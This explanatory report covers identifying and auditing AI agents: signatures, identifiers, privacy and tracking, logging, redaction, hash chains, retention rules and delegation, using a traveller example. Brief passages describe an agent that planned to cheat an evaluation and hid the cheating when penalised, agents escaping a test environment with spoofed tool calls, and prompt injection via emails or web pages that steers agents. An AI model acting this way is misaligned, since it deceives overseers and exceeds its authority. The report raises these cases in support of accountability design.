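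In its simplest form, the signature covers the airline's domain name but not the page requested or the message's contents, so it may not cover the purchase. Until the signature expires, anyone who observes one request could attach it to a different request to the same airline. The draft recommends that signatures expire within 24 hours. An agent can also sign the page address and a digest, a short code computed from the message's contents, and an agent spending €400 has good reason to sign both. The draft leaves the digest optional because most automated visitors only read pages, and computing it would slow down those that send large files.

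The draft also provides no way to cancel a stolen key immediately. The company can remove the key from its published list, but websites may keep accepting it until their stored copies of the list expire. Meunier and Major stress that even when the key is secure, a valid signature does not establish who operates the agent, whether it is harmless or whether anyone authorised the request.

A related draft, the IETF's *Registry and Signature Agent card* (2026), describes a file in which a signer can state its identity, its purpose and how many requests to expect. These resemble the attributes in the 2024 proposal, but they describe the signer rather than a particular instance.

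Cloudflare already recognises signed requests from agents, but in 2025 Staufer and colleagues found only one product that sent them, ChatGPT Agent. *FP-Agent* (2026), a study of how to recognise browsing agents by their technical fingerprints, argues that a voluntary scheme like Web Bot Auth is ineffective when agents don't identify themselves. Meunier and Major designed Web Bot Auth for honest operators who want websites to recognise them. They say that a website can't infer anything about a visitor from a missing signature, not even whether it is a person or a machine.

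### Other standards

Web Bot Auth covers visits to websites. Other standards cover software inside a company, communication between agents, or permission to act for a user, and they identify different things.

SPIFFE, a standard for identifying running software, comes closest to identifying an individual instance. Before issuing a short-lived certificate, it checks properties of the running process, such as which program it is and where it runs. This lets a company distinguish thousands of simultaneous copies of one agent. But a process need not correspond to one user with a history of interaction, because one piece of hardware can handle several users' requests together and, as Arbel and colleagues note, a single conversation can move between many chips. The travel start-up would still need to record which process handled which traveller's conversation.

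Agent2Agent (A2A), a protocol from Google, has each agent publish a card with its name, address and skills. The hotel-booking agent could use one to introduce itself to the traveller's assistant. The operator writes the card and may sign it, but nobody else has to verify its contents. OAuth extensions for acting "on behalf of" a user provide a form of identity binding by identifying the user and the agent separately, so the agent does not have to pose as the user.

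The AIMS draft, submitted to an IETF working group, combines SPIFFE certificates with links to a human or corporate owner. When Otsuka and colleagues reviewed it in April 2026, its security section still read "TODO Security". The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) had published a concept paper on agent identity in February, but it contained no implementation instructions.

| Scheme | What it identifies | Does it single out an instance? |
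|---|---|---|
| 2024 ID proposal | One user's running copy of an agent | Yes |
| Web Bot Auth | The company or product that publishes the keys | No |
| A2A card | An agent offered as a service | No |
| OAuth "on behalf of" token | A user and the software acting for them | Not by itself |
| SPIFFE | A running process | Only if the deployer links the process to a user and conversation |
| AIMS draft | A running process and its owner | Only with the same link |

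Many organisations are not yet choosing between these schemes. In a 2026 survey by the software company Gravitee, which Otsuka and colleagues cite, only 21.9% of organisations treated agents as having their own identities, while 45.6% ran them on shared API keys.

Governments and researchers increasingly agree that agents need some kind of identity. The 2026 Singapore Consensus is a statement of AI safety research priorities with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries. Its companion report lists "traceable identity" among ten principles for managing the risks of agents. Under this principle, people should be able to tell which agent took an action, whom it was acting for and what permission it had. Agents should have unique identifiers that others can verify and time-limited credentials that they cannot pass on. Model developers should announce major changes, such as fine-tuning, so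 that someone rechecks the agent. Cloud companies should tie credentials to the place where the agent runs, so that a thief cannot use them elsewhere.

The principle is less demanding than the 2024 proposal in one respect, because it lets people attribute an action to either an agent or a "deployment", so naming the product might be enough. One example given is ChatGPT's signed requests, which do not identify a particular instance. The report acknowledges that lasting credentials are impractical for agents that exist only briefly. A Chinese standards committee is planning a more specific standard, with identifiers for instances as well as for software packages. With Web Bot Auth alone, the airline could trace the €400 purchase only to the travel start-up, which would have to check its own records to find which copy of the agent bought the ticket.

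## Could an agent's identifier be used to track its user?

An identifier such as 8c41f7 contains no personal data, but it can still expose the traveller if the assistant shows the same one everywhere. In the IDs paper, Chan and colleagues compare this with cookies, the small files that websites store in a browser to recognise it later. An advertising network with code on many sites can read its cookie on each of them and piece together a browsing history. Similarly, outsiders could record which interactions an agent's ID appears in. Users can delete cookies and browsers can block them, but an agent ID is harder to avoid because the agent's software deliberately sends it to every shop.

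### Three shops, one identifier

Suppose the assistant orders from two shops on Monday evening before it buys the flight. It pays with single-use card numbers and has the parcels sent to a locker, so neither shop learns the traveller's name. But the airline needs the name for the ticket.

| Shop | What it stores with 8c41f7 | What it can infer alone |
|---|---|---|
| Online pharmacy | Compression stockings, 20:10 | An unnamed customer may have a circulation problem |
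| Bookshop | A guide to job interviews, 20:25 | An unnamed customer may be looking for work |
| Airline | A €400 ticket for Friday, 20:40, with the passenger's name | A named customer is going away for the weekend |

If all three sell their records to the same data broker, the broker can match them by identifier and learn that a named person has a possible medical condition and may be flying to a job interview. *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?* (Flanagan, 2026) describes a similar case, in which a traveller with a medical condition wants a suitable flight to an interview without their employer finding out. A browsing history would show that the traveller visited some airline websites, while the agent's requests could also show what the traveller was trying to do and under what constraints.

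*Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) calls what is known about an agent in one domain its partial identity, and the union of these across all domains its total identity. The pharmacy holds one partial identity, and the broker is assembling the total. Some designs make the broker's task easy. *TessIndex* (2026) gives each agent a random 96-bit identifier for linking records about it, and binds the agent to an accountable owner. A broker can use the same links that an investigator needs.

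Withholding the user's name may not keep them anonymous. Chan and colleagues warn that timestamps and details of an agent's activities, which an incident report might contain, could help a third party identify the user. For example, a report on agent 8c41f7 might give only the route, the date and the time of booking. If 300 of the start-up's users flew that weekend, 12 of them took that route and only one of those 12 booked on Monday evening, a colleague who knows the traveller's plans can work out whose assistant it was.

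Some agents reveal who their users are through the tasks they do. In *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents*, He, Shan and colleagues (2026) give the example of an agent that books one household's appointments. They helped build a national identity system for agents in China and concede that no identity system can prevent this kind of exposure.

The risk grows the longer an agent keeps the same identifier. An assistant that keeps one for years could reveal what its user buys, reads and worries about. Chan and colleagues wrote in the visibility paper that if agents take over enough of people's activities, information about agents might amount to information about their users. *AgentDID* (2026), which proposes a way for agents to authenticate themselves, acknowledges that repeated interactions can reveal sensitive patterns of behaviour but leaves privacy to future work.

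### Ranking, refusal and influence

According to the IDs paper, companies that issue IDs may also want to include details about users that correlate with fraud, and services could then rank users by them. But such a detail may not itself cause fraud. For instance, if assistants that make bookings at 3 a.m. were involved in more fraud, an airline that turned them away would also turn away nurses on night shifts. Chan and colleagues compare this with software for detecting toxic language, which can be biased against African American English. They add that refusing people could be unjust even where the detail does cause the problem.

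A lasting identifier also lets outsiders try to influence a particular person's agent. Advertisers who recognise a browser can show its owner an advertisement, but if they recognise an agent's identifier, such as 8c41f7, they can address the software that chooses the user's hotel. They might add text to a page that only this agent sees, telling it to recommend their product. Political actors might try to get an agent to influence how its user votes. Any website can already plant instructions for every agent that visits, but targeted instructions could be more persuasive, and researchers who visited the same page would not see them.

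Chan and colleagues presented these harms in 2024 as possibilities that needed study. *Private Again* (Mukherjee and Chang, 2026) argues that agents could instead protect people from profiling. If an agent had no lasting identity and paid with a single-use card, a shop could not infer its user's race or income and so could not use them to set prices. However, Mukherjee and Chang admit that device fingerprints, payment data, a delivery address or links between sessions might defeat this protection.

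Mukherjee and Chang also point out that anonymous agents can make discrimination harder to prove. In an American court, a customer usually has to show that a shop treated similar people outside the customer's group better, or that a practice hurt a protected group as a whole. If every customer is an anonymous agent, the shop has no records that the customer could use to show either. A shop could still discriminate against people who don't have such an agent, and Mukherjee and Chang expect these to be mostly people with less money and technical skill.

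### Making the records harder to match

The simplest protection is to change the identifier often. In *The End Of Universal Lifelong Identifiers*, Palakodety (2025) argues against permanent identifiers for people, such as US Social Security numbers. Many institutions store the same number, so anyone who obtains their records can use it to link them. AI has made this easier by extracting numbers from scanned forms and matching records across documents. Language models can also memorise numbers from training data, and nobody can recall a model once it is distributed. Palakodety therefore wants identifiers that, even after they leak, cannot be linked to a person's later activity.

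A new identifier for each trip would keep the traveller's March purchases separate from those in November. It would not help on Monday evening, when the assistant visits all three shops within half an hour. Changing identifiers also conflicts with a goal of the IDs paper, which advises linking each new ID to its predecessors so that an agent's incidents remain traceable. The deployer would have to keep those links private, because a shop with access to them could track the traveller across trips.

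To stop the broker from matching the three records of Monday's purchases by identifier, the assistant would need a different identifier for each seller, often called a pairwise identifier. The start-up could compute it from a secret key, the instance's internal number and the seller's web address. The pharmacy would see p-31, the bookshop b-77 and the airline a-52. A seller would see the same identifier if the assistant came back, so the airline could still handle a refund.

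The rest of the ID must not reveal that the shops are dealing with the same instance. If all three shops receive a link to the same incident page for this instance, they can use the link's address as a shared identifier. The shops may also compare network addresses or the agent's browser fingerprints. *Who Owns This Agent?* (2026), a paper on tracing agents to their owners, lists unique markers for web pages, such as an invented product number or support-case number. Pairwise identifiers therefore remove the easiest way to match records but leave slower, less certain ones.

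Selective disclosure reduces how much each shop learns. An agent can hold verifiable credentials, which Otsuka and colleagues describe as signed statements that the holder keeps in a digital wallet and presents without going through a central identity provider. The airline might ask for proof that the assistant may spend €400 and receive it without learning the traveller's age, address or total budget. Chan and colleagues note that it's difficult to stop a shop from passing on the information it receives.

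Hiding attributes does not by itself prevent tracking. A conventional digital signature is a long number, and if the agent shows the same one to every shop, the shops can match it like any other identifier. Anonymous credentials avoid this by letting the agent keep the signature private and give each shop a fresh mathematical proof that it holds a valid one. Shops cannot tell from two such proofs whether they came from the same agent.

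A service may also want to know that a real person is behind an agent. A personhood credential is an anonymous credential for this purpose. An issuer checks once that an applicant is a real person who has not enrolled before, and the holder can then prove this to a shop without revealing their identity. This would stop someone with a thousand agents from passing as a thousand customers, but Chan and colleagues point out that a proof of personhood doesn't identify an AI system. It also doesn't show that the person asked for a particular purchase. People can lend or sell credentials, and He and colleagues expect a black market in verified identities, because every system of real-name registration has produced one.

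Finally, an intermediary can know the user's name and reveal it only in response to a lawful demand. The deployer is the obvious candidate, since it can match an identifier to a customer account. Mukherjee and Chang suggest that companies providing agents keep records and release them only when a judge approves. But a database that matches identifiers to accounts is also a target for attackers.

The Chinese system that He and colleagues describe splits the knowledge of who owns an agent between two agencies. The Ministry of Public Security verifies the person and stores the name with a reference number. The State Information Center stores the same reference number with the agent's identifier, but never receives the name. To identify an agent's owner, a legal authority must compel the Center to hand over the reference number and then compel the Ministry to look it up. A thief who broke into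 only one agency could not identify an agent's owner, but a state that can compel both agencies could. A hotel cheated by an anonymous agent would have to start an official investigation to find out whom to sue. When He and colleagues wrote in July 2026, the system was due to launch by the end of September.

That system would not have protected the traveller on Monday evening. Each agent has the same public identifier at every service, and the authors acknowledge that services could combine their records of it. They argue that the resulting profile would identify only the agent. But in the example, the airline already has the traveller's name and could link it to that profile.

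### Blocking an agent without tracking it

Chan and colleagues' argument for IDs depends on the linking that these methods prevent. When several services report problems with the same ID, the deployer can tell that one agent caused them and shut it down. But if the assistant is p-31 at the pharmacy and b-77 at the bookshop, the bookshop can't tell that the pharmacy's warning about p-31 applies to b-77.

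Each shop can still block the identifier it knows, which may be enough for minor nuisances. But an agent that visits a thousand shops can misbehave once at each before they all block it. The block also fails if the user can get a new identifier by opening a new chat. To prevent this, the issuer could derive the identifier from the person instead of the instance, as the Chinese system does with its reference number. That number stays the same however many agents a person uses, but another organisation would receive a different number for the same person. With such a number, the pharmacy could keep out a spammer who switched agents, but it would also keep out a traveller who had already replaced a hijacked assistant.

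The deployer can resolve much of the conflict. The pharmacy reports p-31 to the start-up, the bookshop reports b-77, and the start-up sees that both identifiers belong to the same instance and stops it. The shops never learn that they had a customer in common. The start-up learns little more about the traveller, because it runs the assistant and can already see where it goes. For ordinary purchases through a commercial assistant, this seems better than one identifier for the whole web. It fails if the deployer ignores complaints or is dishonest, and it can't work where users run agents on their own hardware.

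A central registry could do the same job. In the Chinese system, services that require accountability check an agent's credential at every call, so a revoked credential stops working at the next call without anyone having to learn the owner's name. But the services never see the person's reference number, so even a shop that can follow an agent across the web can't ban an owner who registers another agent. Only authorised government agencies can request a block on the person, and He and colleagues had not settled which agencies qualify or how the person could appeal.

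Palakodety's proposal uses cryptography to check a block list without naming anyone. It concerns people's identifiers, but an agent could use it as follows:

1. The traveller generates a private list of random identifiers and condenses it into one short code, called a commitment. The code doesn't reveal the list, but the traveller can later prove that a given identifier was on it.
2. A coordinator adds the commitment to a list of approved ones. It also keeps a list of blocked commitments, and publishes a similar short code for each of the two lists.
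3. At the pharmacy, the assistant shows one identifier with a zero-knowledge proof, which establishes that a statement is true without revealing anything else. The statement is that the identifier belongs to some commitment that is on the approved list and not on the blocked list.

The pharmacy learns that the traveller is in good standing, but can't link this visit to any other unless the traveller chooses to reuse an identifier. If the assistant misbehaves, the pharmacy has only that identifier. The coordinator never learns which identifiers belong to which commitment, so it doesn't know which commitment to block, and the proposal doesn't explain how the coordinator would find out. Services could publish the identifiers of offenders and have every visitor prove that none of them is theirs. In a simple version, that proof takes more work to make as the list grows.

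Palakodety acknowledges other limits. The proofs require substantial computation on the user's side, people have to keep secrets safe, and the system brings its full benefit only when every service has adopted it. A block list also can't include people who never enrolled, such as attackers abroad. A service could require proof of enrolment from everyone, but it would then also turn away harmless visitors who had not enrolled.

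### What are engineers trying to identify?

In late 2026, the engineers who write identity standards were still discussing what an agent's identifier should refer to. OAuth gives each piece of client software an identifier. Flanagan (2026), in *OAuth Is Asking What Authorization Needs to Become*, reports that the IETF's OAuth group held a series of meetings from September to reconsider old assumptions, partly because software now acts with less human involvement. At the IETF's November meeting in San Francisco, the OAuth group and the group working on identities for running software discussed whether a client identifier refers to a program or to one running instance of it. Flanagan writes that engineers have not always been precise about the difference.

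She argues that the answer depends on why someone wants to identify the agent. Working out who is liable for an overspent budget may require knowing which parties took part and what authority each had. A website that only offers agents a more efficient page may not need to identify them. A service can also confirm that an agent is authorised to act without learning who authorised it. On this view, the airline should ask for proof that the assistant may spend €400, but it doesn't need an identifier that the pharmacy would recognise.

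Flanagan worries most that the information agents exchange to establish trust will let services link one person's activities, after years of work to limit such tracking on the web. The November meeting also included a session on whether to start a group on tracing what agents do when they delegate. The IETF agenda set aside ten minutes for an architecture overview covering the difference between logging and auditing, and "Privacy & Scope". The organisers did not allow anyone to present draft solutions.

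## What should a record of an agent's activity contain?

Suppose the traveller complains that the €400 ticket is for the wrong Friday, and the travel start-up has traced the purchase to one copy of its assistant. The start-up can work out what went wrong only from what it stored at the time. A fuller record gives it a better chance of finding the cause, but also holds more about the traveller, who may have told the assistant about a medical condition or a job interview.

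### What each part of a record can reveal

Ezell and colleagues divide the causes of agent incidents into three types. System factors belong to the product, such as its training data, the deployer's standing instructions or faults in the scaffolding (the code that passes information between the model and its tools). Contextual factors come from the particular task, such as a vague request, a tool that fails or a web page with hidden instructions. Cognitive errors are failures in how the agent handled the task. It may overlook or misunderstand an input, choose a bad course of action or carry out a good one incorrectly. The term "cognitive error" describes observable behaviour and doesn't assume that agents think as people do.

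A single incident can have causes of all three types. The table shows which information helps find each type, according to Ezell and colleagues, and gives examples of what each item may expose.

| Part of the record | Causes it can reveal | What it may expose |
|---|---|---|
| Deployer's standing instructions (system prompt) | System | The deployer's product design |
| User's requests | Contextual | The traveller's plans, health or finances |
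| Outside information, such as web pages and emails | Contextual | Other people's messages, confidential documents |
| Scaffolding logs | System | How the deployer's software and filters work |
| Reasoning text | All three | Guesses about the traveller, repeated private details |
| Responses and actions, including tool calls | All three | Purchases, messages, login details |
| Timestamps, identifiers and location | All three | Daily routine and whereabouts |
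| Configuration, such as model version and settings | All three, mainly by allowing a rerun | The deployer's choice of supplier |
| Tool versions, permissions, errors and stored data | Contextual | Account settings, contents of a shopping basket |

In the traveller's case, the standing instructions might tell the assistant to read "Friday" as the nearest one, which would affect every user. The traveller might have written "next Friday", which some people use for this week and others for the week after. Or the assistant might have understood the date but entered a different one on the airline's form. To tell which of these happened, the start-up needs the instructions, the request and the call to the airline's booking system. With the call alone, it would know which date the assistant booked but not which date the traveller wanted.

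Investigators sometimes also have to rerun the agent, for example to test whether a different instruction would have prevented the mistake. To do this, they need the complete inputs, the same model version and the same settings, such as temperature, which controls how much the model's answers vary.

A complete log of one conversation is not always enough to explain a failure. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made its GPT-4o model excessively flattering. The company suspected that several training changes, each of which had looked beneficial, had together caused the problem. Nothing in a user's chat would have shown this. Ezell and colleagues therefore want developers to keep a change log for each version of a model, covering its training data, training methods and scaffolding.

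### Reasoning text is a lead

Many agents write out their reasoning before they act, and this text, often called a chain of thought, is among the most informative parts of a record. Baker and colleagues (2025), cited by Ezell and colleagues, found that an OpenAI agent had written down a plan to cheat in an evaluation by skipping software tests. A log of its final answer might have shown only that it had finished the job.

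But the reasoning text may not reflect how the model arrived at its action. Baker and colleagues also found that penalising models for writing about cheating could lead them to hide the cheating. If the assistant wrote that it chose a flight because it was cheapest, the start-up should still check the prices it saw and the options it rejected, because the real reason may be a bad one. The text also creates its own privacy risk, since the assistant may write down a guess about something the traveller never told anyone, such as that they are looking for a new job.

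Ezell and colleagues recommend that companies store complete inputs and outputs by default, with anonymised user and session identifiers, and put only redacted or non-sensitive parts into incident reports. Chan and colleagues are more cautious in the visibility paper. They describe logs ranging from summaries or samples to a record of everything an agent does, and say that the risk of the activity should determine how much a deployer collects. The disagreement matters because redacting a report doesn't protect the traveller if someone steals the complete record behind it.

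### What each party can record

The start-up's record covers more of the purchase than the airline's, but both are useful. Chan and colleagues expect the deployer's log to be better for understanding how a tool affects the agent's behaviour, and the tool provider's log better for understanding the tool's effects. An airline might also study its log to improve its booking interface or prevent abuse.

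Comparing the two logs can narrow down where a fault occurred. If the start-up's log shows a request for 12 June and the airline's shows a request for 5 June, something changed the date on the way. If both show 5 June, the mistake happened earlier, and the airline can't help explain it because it never saw what the traveller asked for.

The deployer's records can have gaps too. An agent that operates a browser may leave a log that is mostly screenshots. Ezell and colleagues point out that the screenshots may not show whether the user accepted a website's data policy in an earlier session. Operator, an OpenAI agent, used its own browser instead of the user's, so OpenAI could obtain more of this information. When an agent uses the user's browser, the user may be the only one who knows which accounts the agent could reach, which cookies were active or what software was on the computer. Developers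 could ask users to volunteer these details after an incident, as many software companies do after a crash. In the hotel booking, another company also has a log, which the start-up may have no right to see.

### Removing names without losing the evidence

If the start-up wants an outside engineer to repair the assistant, it will probably remove customers' names from the activity record first. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Where the Evidence Lives*, tested how much this protects customers and how much it hinders repairs. They built three workflows that process data belonging to several invented customers, using real file and database operations. In one example, the software should select 64 records belonging to customer A, but a wrong setting makes it select 16 belonging to customer B.

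The main experiment used 240 scripted runs, 210 with a planted fault and 30 without. The seven kinds of fault included incomplete reads of the data, altered amounts and records from the wrong customer. The researchers prepared 15 versions of each run's record. A rule-based repair program read a version and could change up to two settings. Other software reran the workflow with those changes and compared the output with the correct answer. A matching program searched the same version for clues to the customer's identity and ranked 32 candidates.

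Six of the 15 versions show the main results. "Singled out" means the matching program ranked the right customer alone at the top. "Exposed" means it found that customer's full identifier or email address, even if other candidates scored equally high.

| Version of the record | Correct output after a fault (of 210) | Customer singled out (of 240) | Customer exposed (of 240) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 210 | 65 | 240 |
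| Pattern-based redaction | 140 | 225 | 163 |
| Removal of customer fields | 140 | 221 | 226 |
| Counts, settings and other metadata only | 115 | 0 | 0 |
| Comparison facts | 210 | 0 | 0 |
| Pseudonyms that change with each run | 210 | 0 | 0 |

Pattern-based redaction blanks out text shaped like an email address, a phone number or another known identifier. This prevented the repair program from comparing the requested customer with the owner of the records, so it missed all 60 faults involving the wrong customer's data, along with ten faults in amounts. Of the 210 faults, 20 left the output correct anyway. Among the 190 runs that needed repair, redaction reduced the number repaired from 190 to 120.

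Redaction also missed some of the information that identified the customer. Some notifications encoded an email address, split it between fields or wrote out the "at" and "dot". When the matching program searched mainly for direct copies and simple encodings, it singled out the customer in 49 runs. When it also searched for disguised spellings and fragments of identifiers, it did so in 225. The figure for the original record was lower, at 65, only because that record also exposed other customers, and the program often couldn't determine which one was correct. Redaction removed some of the other customers' names, which made the right one easier to identify.

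Two methods allowed every repair to be made while preventing the matching program from identifying anyone. With comparison facts, the company's own software checks whether the records belong to the requested customer and includes only the answer. With pseudonyms, the software replaces each identity with a code that stays the same within a run but changes in the next, so the engineer can still see that the requested customer and the records' owner are different people.

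The repair program and the comparison facts used the same selected vocabulary, which could have made the facts look more useful than they are. Xu and colleagues therefore tried a separately written program on another 42 faulty runs. It produced the correct output in all 42 runs with pseudonyms, in 39 with comparison facts and in 28 with either form of redaction. They had decided beforehand that a method could lose at most two repairs, so comparison facts failed by one repair. In two of the three lost cases, the facts omitted a setting that the program needed to locate the fault.

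The researchers also tested whether an attacker could tell that two records came from the same customer and input data, using a scale on which 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. In one of the three workflows, the attack scored 0.96 with pseudonyms and 0.66 with comparison facts. In the other two, it scored the same with both methods.

None of the 15 versions stopped a much simpler attack. An attacker who already knew how many rows of data each customer had could match those numbers to the count in the record, which identified the customer in 97 of 240 runs. When the researchers removed seven counters from the version with comparison facts, this attack found no matches and the original repair program still handled all 210 faults. They didn't test this reduced version against the linking attack or with the second repair program. In the traveller's record, the price and time of the purchase could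 give the same kind of clue to anyone who had seen the card statement.

These were small, artificial workflows with planted faults and a limited set of permitted repairs. The researchers also designed the pseudonyms to cover the forms of identifier the matching program looked for, so the zeros do not show that a determined attacker would fail. Another test, with a small language model, suggests that real agents would be harder to protect. Even with the customer fields removed, the model's explanations, tool calls and tool responses alone exposed the customer in 127 of 144 runs. The experiment gives good reason to distrust simple redaction and to test whether any alternative both allows repairs and resists attacks.

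### Showing that nobody changed the record

The start-up may be tempted to alter a record that makes it look at fault. A hash chain makes such changes detectable. It uses a hash function, a calculation that turns any text into a short code. The same text always gives the same code, and changing even one character changes the code.

The chain includes the previous entry's code in each new entry before computing the next code. In this example the codes are invented and much shorter than real ones:

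| Entry | Content | Previous code | New code |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20:37, traveller asks for a flight on Friday | None | a91f |
| 2 | 20:38, assistant finds a €400 ticket | a91f | 3c07 |
| 3 | 20:40, assistant pays €400 | 3c07 | e5d2 |

Suppose the start-up later changes the second entry to "traveller approves a €400 ticket". Its code would change from 3c07 to, say, 88b1, but the third entry would still contain 3c07, and anyone checking the chain would notice the mismatch. The start-up could avoid this by recalculating the third entry's code as well. The final code would then differ from e5d2, but this would reveal the change only if someone else had a copy of the original code. The assistant could therefore send e5d2 to the traveller with the receipt. Without an outside copy, the start-up could rewrite the whole chain or drop its last entries undetected.

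The outside copy proves that these three entries existed, in this order, when the traveller received the code, but not that they were true. If the assistant never recorded that it had seen a €250 ticket, the chain is still intact and shows no sign of the omission. The start-up can't replace the traveller's name with a pseudonym in the sealed record without changing the codes, so it would have to keep the original and make a separate copy for sharing.

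Kainan and Hershman (2026), in *Agentic process evidence*, propose something similar for agents that write software. Both work at JFrog, which sells tools for managing software releases. When an agent finishes a change to a program, their system computes a code for each log of the work and puts the codes in a signed statement about that change. They acknowledge that the signature doesn't prove the statement is complete or true, or stop anyone from deleting it. However, a company could refuse to release software that arrived without its statement. The paper describes a design but reports no trial of it.

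The source of the entries also matters. Kainan and Hershman mention a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment. An independent review found spoofed tool calls in roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. Software between the agent and its tools can record the calls that actually pass through. Kainan and Hershman also want logs stored where the agent can't reach them.

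### How long should the record last?

Model providers usually delete business customers' data quickly. According to Anthropic's *How long do you store my organization’s data?*, the company deletes API inputs and outputs within 30 days, unless the customer has agreed to different terms or Anthropic needs them to enforce its policies or comply with the law. Some customers have had zero-retention contracts. Under OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), the company does not keep eligible customers' prompts or the model's responses after processing a request.

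Even when a customer has zero retention, OpenAI keeps images that its systems flag as possible child sexual abuse material, because the law requires it to report them. For these customers, some API features may also store data that an application needs later.

Anthropic has restricted zero retention for its most capable models. Since June 9, 2026, customers have had to let it keep their prompts and outputs for 30 days, and its *Covered Models* now applies the rule to Claude Fable and Mythos versions 5 to 5.2. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* explains that some attacks become visible only across many requests. For example, an attacker may send hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden prompt, hoping that one works. Anthropic said in a risk report, quoted in Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026), that it expected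 the rule to be unpopular and to put its business at risk.

OpenAI also says it needs to look across interactions, but it is trying to do so without reading customers' data. It announced Private Safety Processing in August 2026. Axios reported that the system looks for patterns of misuse and sends OpenAI a narrow warning signal without the prompts or responses behind it. The data stays on the customer's infrastructure, or OpenAI stores it encrypted with keys the customer controls.

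Anthropic followed in September with a comparable arrangement. *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes automated monitoring of data that customers can keep in their own cloud accounts. Warnings go to the customer's staff, and no Anthropic employee has to review the data. Anthropic plans to introduce the arrangement in phases, starting in autumn 2026. In the meantime, it lets eligible customers use Fable with zero retention for internal business applications, which probably excludes a start-up selling a travel assistant to the public. Under both companies' new systems, somebody still stores the data for a time, even when the provider can't read it.

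All these terms apply to the model provider's copy. The start-up can keep its own record for longer, and the traveller may need it to. If the assistant makes a mistake in March when buying a ticket for a weekend in June, the traveller may notice only at the airport, two months after a 30-day log has been deleted. Ezell and colleagues suggest a standard storage period that companies extend when an incident needs investigation. They would also allow longer storage from the start for agents that make purchases through users' accounts, such as the travel assistant.

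Harms that emerge slowly, such as bias in a hiring agent, require much longer storage, because the employer may have replaced the agent before anyone notices the harm. Chan and colleagues therefore argue that logs may have to outlast the agent by a long time. If a new agent takes over the old one's instructions and memory, investigators may also need to join their logs. Anthropic designed the new 30-day rules to catch misuse that develops over days or weeks, so they don't meet the need for longer storage.

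A longer retention period need not cover every record. An employer could delete interview transcripts fairly soon and keep the hiring decisions, the agent's version and enough information about applicants to test for bias. The start-up could keep the requested date, the booked date and the approval until after the trip, and delete the reasoning text earlier. But nobody can be sure in advance which details investigators will need. Storage also costs money, and data protection law may limit how long a company can keep records about identifiable people.

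### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act requires logs for high-risk systems. These include systems for uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment, and certain AI systems in products covered by the safety laws in Annex I. The logging duties would apply to the hiring agent but probably not to the travel assistant, because buying flights is not a listed use.

Under *Article 12* of the EU AI Act (artificialintelligenceact.eu), a high-risk system must be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The events must be relevant to identifying risks or substantial modifications, to the provider's monitoring of the system after release, or to the deployer's monitoring of its operation.

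Article 19, on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires the company that provides the system to keep the logs it controls for at least six months. The European Commission's *Article 26* sets the same minimum for deployers. In both cases the period must suit the system's purpose, so six months may be too short. Other laws, particularly on data protection, can change the requirement. Banks and other financial institutions subject to EU rules on internal governance keep the logs with the records that financial law already requires.

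The phrase "under their control" matters when a company builds on someone else's model. A recruitment firm can keep the prompts it sends and the answers it receives, but not logs that only the model provider holds. Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues (2026) examined this situation with a bank's developers and compliance staff in *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*. They found that the Act gives such firms limited practical guidance, and that missing information from the model provider may make it hard for them to show compliance.

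None of these duties applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moved their starting date to December 2, 2027 for the uses in Annex III and August 2, 2028 for the products in Annex I. Systems on the market by then are exempt unless their design later changes significantly, but providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030. The regulation also lets the EU's AI Office order companies it supervises to retain data the office needs to assess their compliance.

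The Act specifies minimum contents only for remote biometric identification, which includes recognising people's faces at a distance. Those logs must show when each use began and ended, which database the system searched, what input produced a match and who verified the result. For other high-risk systems, the contents depend on the three purposes. The Act sets no format for an agent's session and does not specifically require logs to include reasoning text or tool calls. Kainan and Hershman's format for software development requires a session identifier, the name and version of the software running the agent, and a timeline with at least one event, but the name of the AI model is optional.

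## Can an action be traced when agents delegate to other agents?

The flight involved only one agent and one airline, but the hotel booking involves more parties. Suppose the traveller asks for a room at the Hotel Miramar for at most €250. The assistant passes the job to a booking company's agent, which finds a room for €220 and starts a sub-agent to pay for it. The sub-agent pays the Hotel Mirador by mistake.

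Every login was valid. The traveller had signed in to the assistant, the travel start-up had an account with the booking company, and the sub-agent used the booking company's credentials at the payment service. But no record links the payment to the traveller's instruction. The payment service knows only that the booking company sent €220 to the Mirador. The booking company knows that its agent handled 500 requests that evening and started many payments. The start-up's log ends where the assistant handed over the job.

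*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) describes how an attacker could exploit such a gap. In the paper's example, a user asks an agent to summarise the invoices in an inbox, and one email contains an instruction to make a payment. The agent passes the instruction to a finance sub-agent without mentioning that the user allowed it only to read. The payment service receives a valid credential and pays. Security engineers call this the confused deputy problem, in which a program uses its legitimate powers for someone who doesn't have them.

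Delegation can also go wrong without an attacker. Tallam (2026) argues in *Authorization Propagation in Multi-Agent AI Systems* that an out-of-date permission or a badly configured chain of agents is enough.

### Linking each agent to the one before it

The agent ID that Chan and colleagues proposed in 2024 has a field for related instances. When the booking agent starts the sub-agent, the booking company would list the booking agent as the parent in the sub-agent's ID, and the sub-agent as a child in the booking agent's ID. An investigator could then work upwards from the payment to the assistant. Someone trying to stop the whole job could work downwards from the assistant to find every agent still running. The upward links are easier to keep accurate because the parent already exists when the child starts, but the start-up learns of a new child at the booking company only if that company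 reports it.

Links between agents are not enough when one agent works for many people. They would show that the sub-agent came from the booking agent, but not which of the 500 requests it was working on. The companies therefore also need to number each handover and record which one led to it. Suppose the traveller's instruction to the assistant is D1, the assistant's request to the booking agent is D2 and the payment job is D3. The record for D3 then lists D2 as its parent, and the record for D2 lists D1.

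### Naming both the user and the agent

OAuth's "on behalf of" extensions identify the user and the agent separately, so a log can show which of them acted. The assistant sends its own credential and the traveller's token to an authorisation server, which returns a new token that identifies the traveller in one field and the assistant in another. If the traveller is no longer online, a related method sends an approval request to their phone. Otsuka and colleagues doubt that people could keep up with the requests agents would generate.

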